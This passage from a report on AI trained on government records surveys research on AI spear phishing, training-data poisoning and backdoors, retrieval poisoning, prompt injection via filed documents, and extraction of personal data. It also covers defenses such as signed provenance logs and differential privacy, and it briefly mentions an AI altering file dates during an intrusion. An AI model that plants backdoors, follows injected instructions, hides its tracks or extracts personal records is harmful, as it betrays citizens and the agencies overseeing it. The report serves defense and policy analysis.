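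A human researcher who spent seven minutes on each target, using the same kind of public information, got clicks from 24 of 99 people. That suggests the models were limited more by their writing than by a lack of facts. Better models may already have closed the gap. In a trial with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients, against 12 percent for a control email. But each group had about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a large difference between the AI and expert emails.

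Details that only insiders know may matter more than the amount of detail. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. Participants said they would click on 31.9 percent of the emails when the model was given only their workplace, and 43.0 percent when it was also given their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. They knew the emails were fake, so these are stated intentions rather than real clicks. Wrong details made them suspicious. In an earlier university trial, reported in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), about 10 percent of recipients entered their login details, and whether the emails used internal or external information about the organization significantly affected their success.

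None of these trials used stolen government records, which would give a fraudster accurate facts that a web search can't find, such as an identity number or a tax debt. Such records would also let a fraudster personalize emails to more people. The German researchers found nothing online about 48 percent of the university's staff and could send them only generic emails. A national register would have had an entry for almost all of them.

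## Experiments: planting false records in training data

Copying a government store harms the people in it, but changing its records can also harm people who aren't in it, because a model trained on the store will learn from the changes. Most of the evidence about this kind of data poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers plant false documents in their own training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

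### How a false record reaches a model

An attacker needs a way to write to the store, and permission to read records doesn't always include permission to change them. The Danish company login that exposed 8.8 million people was for looking up residents, not editing their entries. But caseworkers type notes into government stores, contractors scan and label old files, and other agencies send updates automatically. An intruder can use any of their logins, or mislead an AI agent that has permission to edit records. Members of the public can also add text without breaking in, because agencies file their complaints, benefit claims and consultation responses.

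The false record then has to get into a training run. Developers usually copy the store, strip out formatting, remove duplicates and discard documents that look low-quality. They split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model on them. If an official later corrects the record in the store, the model's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

Many false documents never reach the final training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the losses for comments that an attacker posts on public websites. The study simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections, text-extraction software kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the language and quality filters. Overall, about 0.13 percent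 of pages would yield a poisoned document, so an attacker who wanted 250 in the final training set would have to try about 190,000 pages.

A government archive would probably lose far fewer planted records. An attacker with a caseworker's login can write to every file the caseworker can, and developers may filter official records lightly because they trust the source.

Some attackers change the labels on training examples, which makes the model worse overall, while backdoor attacks leave its ordinary performance alone, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses. Suppose a customs agency trains a model to flag suspicious import declarations. If someone labels hundreds of smuggling cases as honest, the model will miss more smugglers, and the agency may notice. With a backdoor, the model would wrongly clear only declarations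 containing a phrase the attacker chose, and the agency's testers wouldn't know to try it.

*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) showed that backdoors work in models trained on patient files. Three kinds of model missed cases or raised false alarms when the trigger was present. The attack worked more often when the researchers poisoned more of the data or used a stronger trigger. The altered records were hard to tell from clean ones by eye.

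### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. That assumption made large models seem harder to poison, because 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token training set is roughly 155,000 documents. The team included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

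The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that developers consider efficient, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one and trained every combination three times.

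The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Its success was measured by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share that is of the standard training set for each model size.

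| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The attack worked about as well even though the share of planted records in the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

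Gibberish is a crude goal, so the researchers also tried to make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Again, the number of poisoned examples seen mostly determined whether the attack worked. When they continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

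Most ministries would fine-tune a model that someone else built, and the third set of tests is closer to that case. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service.

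The largest model in the study has 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Arcee's Trinity Large has about 30 times as many. Nothing in the results from 600 million to 13 billion weights suggests that the number of documents needed would start to climb in larger models, but nobody has published the same test at 400 billion. The researchers did not check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

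### 250 notes in a ministry archive

A ministry with 40 million case notes of about 1,000 tokens each would hold 40 billion tokens, as many as the standard training set for the 2-billion-weight model. If the result carried over, 250 false notes would be enough, or one in every 160,000. A clerk who filed one false note each working day would finish in about a year.

Inspectors who read 10,000 randomly chosen notes would have about a 6 percent chance of coming across a false one, and they would need to read about 480,000 to have a 95 percent chance. They would also have to recognize that it was false. Software can easily spot a page of gibberish, but a plausible note about a family that doesn't exist looks like a real one.

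If the archive doubled to 80 million notes, the clerk would still need to plant only about 250, and the inspectors would have to read twice as many notes to have the same chance of finding one. Collecting more records therefore doesn't weaken this kind of attack.

Automatic filters do better than inspectors, but they need a very high catch rate. If an attacker files 2,500 false notes and a filter catches 90 percent of them, 250 remain. To leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiment, the filter would need to catch 96 percent.

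### Medical misinformation

An attacker may not want a trigger. Someone spreading false claims about vaccines, for example, would want the model to repeat them to everyone who asks. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where Oermann works.

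In a study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8 percent. The million tokens came from 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The increase is modest for any one patient, but it would affect everybody who asked about the subject. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which made the problem hard to detect with the usual tests. A tester who knew to ask about vaccines could presumably find it, which isn't true of a backdoor with a secret trigger.

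The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content and missed about 80 of every thousand harmful answers. A hospital would also need to know how often the checker flags correct answers. A benefits office could similarly check an assistant's answers against the published rules.

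### Do backdoors survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results. Poisoned archives would matter much less if this post-training erased planted behavior. Two experiments from 2026 produced conflicting evidence on whether it does.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. When the agent encountered the trigger, the backdoor was meant to make it issue a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's computer, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish.

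The more effective trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. With poison making up 0.1 percent of the training data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. When the trigger was an odd string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

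The high success rates required many poisoned documents. The researchers calculated that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent of the training data, so 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document result. At 2,500 documents, the odd-string trigger still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, but this came from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents had a lower success rate of 0.8 percent. The researchers did not try smaller amounts with the file-path trigger, so the number of documents it needs is unknown.

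For the imaginary ministry, 0.1 percent would be 40,000 case notes. A clerk could not type that many unnoticed, but a dishonest contractor with a bulk upload account might manage it.

Graf and colleagues tried to give models a mild bias instead, such as preferring the carmaker Citroën to Renault. Their models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Poisoning 0.1 percent of tokens moved the largest model 19 percentage points toward the favored company before post-training, but only 2.6 points remained after training on clean examples of good answers. The smallest model kept more of the bias, 7.4 points out of 18.6.

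Post-training removed more of the planted behavior from larger models in one experiment and less in the other, possibly because the planted behaviors differed. Clean examples of balanced answers probably counteract a general bias, whereas an agent's clean training data never includes the trigger, so nothing in it trains the agent to drop the response. The largest model in either experiment had 4 billion weights, too few to show what would happen in a model the size of Trinity Large.

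Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They didn't test behavior that adapts to the situation, such as a coding assistant that adds a different subtle flaw to each program. These experiments also didn't include behavior a corrupt official might want, such as going easy on one company's tax returns. Such favoritism might be easier to plant than a command, because the model only has to change its judgment slightly, but that is a guess.

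### Poison that filters can't see

Filters look for documents that seem strange, but the poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) looked ordinary. The researchers had an AI model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion write short answers to everyday questions, and removed every answer that gave the liking away. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers picked up the liking anyway. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack's success rate in three additional models ranged from 6 to 96 percent, and was zero in models trained on clean answers.

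The researchers tried 11 defenses applied to the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told another model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious answers. In another, a model rewrote every answer in different words. Auditing the finished model sometimes revealed the problem, but less often when the model showed the preference only after a password.

This attack needs far more control over the data than the 250-document one. Most of the training sets were entirely poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A lone clerk could therefore do little with this attack, but a company that a ministry hires to write a whole fine-tuning set could do a lot, as could anyone who had tampered with the AI model the company used.

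### False documents without any training

A government AI assistant that uses retrieval can give false answers even if its model was trained on no false records. The model answers from the few documents that best match a caseworker's question, so an attacker only has to get a false document into that selection. The size of the rest of the archive matters much less, because the model is never given those documents.

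In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, researchers planted five false documents for each target question and got the answer they wanted more than 90 percent of the time, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI. Questions about one person can be even easier to corrupt. If a caseworker asks about a claimant by identity number, the assistant may fetch a single file, so the attacker needs to change only that one.

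The changes to a record can be small. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a chest X-ray report that describes a heart of normal size and normally inflated lungs, and a falsified version that describes a mildly enlarged heart and mildly underinflated lungs. Much of the remaining text is identical. A doctor reading the false report would have no reason to doubt it, and an assistant summarizing it would have no reason to flag it.

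Retrieval poisoning is quicker to cause than training poisoning and easier to undo. A false document starts affecting answers as soon as the search index includes it, and stops when someone deletes it. The agency still has to work out which answers were wrong as a result, so it should record which documents the assistant used for each answer.

### Veritone's exposed training data

It is hard to establish whether anyone has already poisoned a government training set. The investigations described earlier reported no poisoning, but they were mostly looking for stolen records. Veritone, an American AI contractor, is an example of how the opportunity to poison one can arise.

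In March 2024, researchers at the security company UpGuard found two of Veritone's databases open to the internet. Both were on Microsoft's cloud service for government customers, and neither required a password, according to Biometric Update's *AI firm with ties to U.S. government exposes of billions of documents*. One held 464 million documents and the other 1.2 billion. Veritone closed them on March 30, a week after UpGuard found the first. Nobody has said how long they had been open.

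The databases held about 550 gigabytes, including AI training data, employees' login details and material from clients such as the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets*. That averages about 330 bytes per document, so most were probably short entries such as lines from system logs. Some were much more sensitive, including police body-camera footage.

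UpGuard's Greg Pollock told Axios that attackers could change the training data in an exposed database as well as steal login details. There is no report that anyone changed Veritone's data, but a database that lets strangers in without a password often lets them make changes too. In 2022, somebody wiped the open Shanghai police database, which took the same kind of access as altering a few hundred records.

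Others have left their tools open, as Veritone did. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools that anyone on the internet could reach, some of which exposed training data.

### Signatures, logs and checksums

The most relevant government advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its intended readers include federal agencies and defense contractors.

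Several of its recommendations fit together into one system:

1. **Checksums.** Software computes a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each record. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so a mismatch shows that someone or something has altered the record.
2. **Signed revisions.** Whoever changes a record signs the new version with a secret digital key. An outsider without a key can't make a change that looks legitimate.
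3. **A provenance log.** The store keeps a signed history of where each record came from and every later change. People can add to the log but can't edit or delete earlier entries.
4. **A check before training.** If the database fails verification, the developers stop the training run and audit the records.

At 32 bytes each, checksums for the imaginary ministry's 40 million notes would fill about 1.3 gigabytes. The ministry could compare them with last year's set in minutes and list every note that had changed. Most changes in a live archive would be legitimate, so the ministry would also need the signatures to identify those that were not.

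Checksums also protect data that comes from elsewhere. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the images there. The NSA and its partners estimate that poisoning some collections this way costs as little as $60. If the list includes a checksum for each image, the developer can discard any image that no longer matches its checksum.

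None of this helps against a person with a legitimate login who files false records. The clerk's 250 notes would have valid signatures and correct checksums. But once the ministry suspected the clerk, it could use the log to find every note the clerk had filed and retrain the model without them.

The agencies also recommend keeping separate data for testing. Test data shows whether a model has become less accurate, but a test set taken from the same poisoned archive may contain the same false records, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include a secret trigger. The benchmark results in the medical study and in Hu and colleagues' experiment illustrate these limits. A better test set would come from a different source and be kept by people who don't work on the archive.

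Later experiments make two pieces of the advice look weaker. The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, when there are only a few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked just as well against more than 20 times as much clean data. The guidance also treats a sudden change in a model's behavior as a sign of attack and a slow change as normal drift, but a backdoor causes neither until someone uses the trigger.

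Since developers can't be sure of removing every false record, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do. The agent can work in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These controls limit the damage whatever the cause, including ordinary model errors.

Official attention to poisoning has been uneven. In November 2025, a working group representing more than 400 US healthcare organizations named model poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled medical devices. Executive Order 14409 on AI and cyber defense, which President Trump signed in June 2026, does not mention poisoning, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

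### One store to corrupt and one to check

Suppose ten ministries each train a model on their own records. An attacker who wants a backdoor in all ten models has to get into ten archives and, if the 250-document result holds, plant about 2,500 false records. If the ministries merge their archives and train one shared model, the attacker has to get into only one archive and plant about 250 false records to affect every office that uses the model.

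Keeping the archives separate doesn't help if copies of all ten go into the same training run, because the attacker can then target the ministry with the worst security. The Genesis Mission's platform links many agencies' datasets in roughly this way. Training separate models protects the ministries, as does being able to trace and remove one ministry's records from a shared model.

A central store is easier to check in some ways, because one team can run one log and one set of signatures. Ten small archives would need ten teams, and some of the ministries would probably never set one up. But separate archives can be compared with each other, and merging them can make that impossible. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting some web data only if it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would have to change all of them. Government files offer the same protection when the tax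 office and the health service each hold a person's date of birth. If the two dates differ, someone should find out why, but a merged store that keeps only one "correct" date removes the evidence of the discrepancy.

The log also needs protection from the store's administrators, because an intruder with an administrator's login could try to rewrite it, much as Claude altered file dates in the Mexican intrusions. A copy on a separate system, with different administrators, would still show the original entries.

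## Experiments: recovering personal records from AI systems

The experiments in this section test what training data an outsider can recover from a model. A model that has memorized some of a state's records is a second copy of those records, without most of the original's protections.

A database's logins, access logs and rules about which staff can see which fields don't cover what a model trained on it has memorized. Anyone who can query the model can try to extract all of that data, and someone who has the weights doesn't need a login. Later changes to the database don't update the model. Denmark's population register withholds the addresses of people with special protection, but a model trained before someone received that protection might still produce their address.

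### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a training passage when its weights encode the passage, so that it gives the exact wording a very high probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, in which someone gets the model to reproduce the passage. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the other 50. An outsider might know a prefix because agencies' letters and forms follow templates, or because they already have a redacted copy of the file.

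Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. This can harm people even if the model reveals none of the record's text. If an agency trained a model only on people it suspected of benefit fraud, learning that someone's file was in the training data would reveal that the agency suspected them.

A model that resists membership inference can still be vulnerable to extraction. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) warn that developers who test only for membership inference may misjudge the extraction risk.

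### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small open models on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers into 14,500 others. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest two to five times. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and counted how often it produced the right digits.

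| Model | Email appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker wouldn't know which numbers were right, but the model's confidence is a good guide. A correct number had about a 91 percent chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

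Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models leaked much less personal data when it appeared only a few times in training. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples, with each appearing between one and 50 times. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the Enron test, produced 16.4 percent of the details that appeared five times, 64.4 percent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 percent of those that appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of those that appeared ten times and 61.7 percent of those that appeared 50 times.

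The two studies found recovery rates of 73.6 and 16.4 percent for the same model on details repeated five times. Part of the gap may come from the Enron emails, which have been on the web since 2003. The models may already have been trained on some of them, and a phone number may also appear earlier in the same email.

Training settings probably matter too. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied them one at a time and found that memorization rose with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and with a smaller training set. Memorization also kept rising long after the model had stopped improving on new examples. Stopping training at that point prevented much of it, but helped least with rare details that nothing else in the text predicts. In one test, 1 percent of 2,000 training examples asked for a random four-digit number. The model memorized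 those numbers much more strongly than when it trained on those examples alone, because learning the ordinary examples took several more passes through the data. A few unusual cases in a large benefits archive would be similarly prone to memorization.

These results suggest that merging government stores can both reduce and increase memorization. The merged training set is larger, which tends to reduce memorization of each record. But an identity number that appears once in each of ten agencies' files would appear ten times in the merged set, and ten repetitions were enough for two of Noor and colleagues' four models to produce most of the details. Their repeats were exact copies, while the number would be surrounded by different text in each agency's files, so the experiment may overstate the effect of repetition.

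### Names that the model never had to write

Many agencies would train a model to sort or summarize files, so names would appear in what it reads but not in the answers it learns to write. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this case on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital. They trained models to write follow-up plans, then gave them the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name.

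Direct prompting recovered very little. Llama-3.2-1B completed one name correctly after fine-tuning, the same number as before. Larger models did better, but fine-tuning did not consistently improve their results. Gemma-3-12B produced 51 correct names before fine-tuning on the hospital's files and 40 afterward.

The researchers also counted outputs that matched any name in the dataset. Llama-3.2-1B produced 719 different names before training on the files and 1,334 after. The matches before training presumably occurred because many Germans share common names, so the increase is ambiguous evidence of a leak. A list of plausible names also does little harm unless something connects them to a diagnosis.

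Repetition explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often names were recovered, so counting repeats is a poor way to predict which patients are at risk. The researchers suspect that the text around a name, and whether the name helps with the task, matter more.

### Leaked files in web training sets

Government records can also reach a model without any agency training one. Someone posts a leaked file on an open web page, a web crawler copies it into a public archive, and a developer trains a model on the archive. Much leaked data is never collected this way because sellers keep it in private channels or behind a login.

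The Enron emails took a similar, well-documented route, though they came from an official release. A US energy regulator obtained them during an investigation and published them, and they later became part of the Pile, the training collection in the medical misinformation study. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimated that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million internet addresses and 300,000 North American phone numbers, but they did not count how many came from leaks.

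The researchers checked 483 pieces of personal information by hand and gave models the text that came before each one. Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly. It reproduced almost 20 percent of the email addresses and under 5 percent of the phone numbers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that results like these mostly reflect guessing. An email address often consists of a person's name and employer, both of which may appear just before it. They tested three models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. When the prompt contained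 little of the answer, the recovery rate fell almost to zero.

This is strong evidence that a personal detail from an ordinary web page is hard to recover. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where the training set is far smaller and the model may train on each record several times. A model would also be more likely to memorize a leaked file that many sites repost. Taking down the web page wouldn't remove its contents from models already trained on it.

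### Asking questions and holding the weights

If an attacker can only question a model, its operator can limit the number of questions, block answers that look like identity numbers, and keep a log. Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring protection by how many questions an attacker would need. Under their definition, an attacker must ask at least 2^*b* questions on average before the model produces any protected passage of a given length. With *b* = 20, that is about a million questions, which would take nearly three years at 1,000 a day.

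Someone who has copied a small model's weights could run it a million times in a few hours on rented computers, with no logging and no blocked answers. They can also change the model. Developers sometimes continue training a model on other material, which makes it worse at reproducing what it learned earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested whether an attacker could undo this by fine-tuning the model further without using any real private records.

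Researchers trained six models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on unrelated text. Their attack recovered 6 to 21 more addresses out of 100 than direct questions did. GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, had the largest gain, from 42 to 63. The attack did not help a copy that had never seen the addresses, which got 13 right with or without it, presumably by guessing from the names. So the trained models had retained information about the addresses that direct questions did not recover.

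The attack was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random strings, which resemble identity numbers more than email addresses do. It also recovered almost nothing extra after developers used an unlearning method that suppresses chosen details. The attack raised recovery from 71.0 to 71.3 percent after mild unlearning and left it at 32.0 percent after stronger unlearning.

An agency that publishes a model's weights gives everyone this kind of access, so testing the model before release only by asking it questions would understate the risk.

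### Assistants that search a store

An assistant that uses retrieval can leak a record without having memorized it, because it reads the record as it answers. It can copy an identity number exactly, even if the number appears in only one file. How much it can leak depends on which files it can open.

Suppose an office has 500 caseworkers, each allowed to see 200 files, and gives its AI assistant a single login that can open all 100,000. A caseworker could get a file they aren't allowed to see by asking for it, or by asking a vague question that happens to match it. The safest fix is for the search software to check the caseworker's own permissions before it passes any text to the model. Instructing the model not to reveal restricted files is weaker protection, because the model already has the text. In the identification experiments described earlier, agents told to protect privacy had often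 retrieved a person's name even when they left it out of the answer.

Documents can also contain hostile instructions. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. An attacker outside the agency could put such a sentence in a benefit claim. If the assistant followed it, it could add other claimants' details to a letter addressed to the attacker.

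In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches a worker's emails and files. An email from an outsider could make Copilot send internal information out of the company without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

The damage a hostile instruction can do is limited by what the assistant can read and where it can send it. If an assistant can search a central store but can't contact anyone outside the agency, the data would get out only if an employee passed it on. Connecting the same assistant to ten agencies' files would let an instruction in one document reach all of them.

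### Removing duplicates and risky records

Developers can reduce memorization most easily by removing repeated text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found that memorized passages usually shared much more wording with the rest of the training data than passages that were equally easy to learn but weren't memorized. But deduplication software looks for matching documents, so it would keep thirty different letters to the same person even if all of them contained that person's identity number.

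Borkar and colleagues also built a program that predicts which passages a model will memorize before anyone fine-tunes it. They used it to remove the riskiest 10 percent of the training data for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In computer code, the share of passages the model memorized fell from 3.72 to 1.87 percent. In web pages, books and mathematical text it fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on five standard tests changed by no more than 1.7 points.

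The program may be less useful for personal files, because the researchers counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced 50 tokens in a row. That test would miss a letter in which the model got a phone number right but changed a word elsewhere.

### Redaction and synthetic records

Redaction removes names, addresses and numbers before training. Rule-based software is fast enough for huge collections but makes many mistakes. Subramani and colleagues found that about 78 percent of the strings their software flagged as ordinary phone numbers were probably something else, such as part numbers. They did not measure how many real phone numbers the software missed.

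Details that aren't identifiers can still single someone out. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested this with 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 invented patients, each taking an invented drug, and fine-tuned models with up to 20 billion weights. Redaction software removed the names and addresses but left the drugs, and it gave about as little protection as no defense. The test was hard on redaction because the software wasn't designed to catch invented drugs, but a rare diagnosis in a real file would get past it in the same way.

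Synthetic records are artificial replacements that keep the general patterns of the originals. Zhao and colleagues had AI models rewrite each record, replacing rare details with plausible alternatives. This method gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy of those they compared, and more capable rewriting models generally protected privacy better.

Rewriting also introduces errors. In one published example, the model replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer drug, in the record of a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A hospital that trained a model on many such records would be teaching it false medical information. If an outside company runs the rewriting model, the hospital has to send that company the original files. Rewriting also provides no mathematical guarantee that a real patient's details will be removed.

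### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record. S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that would produce Anna's phone number. The formula means that the probability of getting such a model with Anna's record in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

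The table shows what this allows, ignoring δ, for an attacker who starts out 1 percent sure that Anna's record was in the training data.

| ε | e^ε | How sure the attacker could become, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

At ε = 1, Anna has good protection whatever the attacker does, but at ε = 8 the formula alone guarantees very little. The value of δ also matters, because a procedure that published each record with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the formula with δ = 0.00001. In a register of 6 million people, it would expose about 60.

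Measured leakage is usually far below these limits, which allow for an attacker who knows every other record and uses the best possible method. Noor and colleagues trained their models with ε = 5 by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. None of their 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, even for details that appeared 50 times. Extraction also failed at ε = 8 in a smaller set of tests. The formal guarantee covers one example at a time, so for 50 copies it weakens to ε = 250, which is too weak to rule out extraction. The same problem arises when one person has many records in a state store, unless developers apply the limit to each person instead of each record.

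Differential privacy lowers a model's accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B scored 78.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4 percent with differential privacy, where guessing would score about 33 percent. Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5 to 73.8 percent. On the German discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues' models lost only about two points, and the number of outputs that matched a name in the files fell by almost 80 percent on average. But when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt instead of one, the protected model produced slightly more correct names than the unprotected one.

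Synthetic data needs the same care, because a program that generates artificial records can reproduce real ones from its training data. *Generating Synthetic Mixed-type Longitudinal Electronic Health Records for Artificial Intelligent Applications* (2021) describes applying differential privacy to a generator of synthetic hospital records.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose an alternative to differential privacy that does not guarantee privacy. They train one model on half of the data and a second on the other half. They penalize the second model whenever it predicts a token much more confidently than the first does, since that usually means it is memorizing a record instead of learning a general pattern. This removed most of the memorization with little loss of accuracy, while differential privacy erased most of the gains from fine-tuning. But the finished model learns from only half of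 the records, and the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Larger models and real government data

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 20 billion weights, but a government might use one with hundreds of billions. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models of five sizes, from 500 million to 14 billion weights, and found that memorization grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83. If that trend continued to 400 billion weights, the size of Trinity Large, a model would memorize roughly 4 to 16 times as much as the 14-billion one. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend fitted to five models far beyond the size of the largest.

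The other evidence on model size is mixed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size once they stopped training at the best point. In Szep and colleagues' tests, larger models produced more correct names overall, but above 8 billion weights, fine-tuning did not reliably increase that number. Small models are still useful for testing, because Borkar and colleagues' largest model also memorized 93 to 95 percent of the passages that their smallest one did. An agency that finds a leak in a small trial model should therefore expect it in the full-size model, but finding no leak in the small model would be much weaker evidence that the full-size model is safe.

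Commercial models can memorize long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering entire books, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. This may not extend to tax returns, which normally don't appear on the web many times as popular books do.

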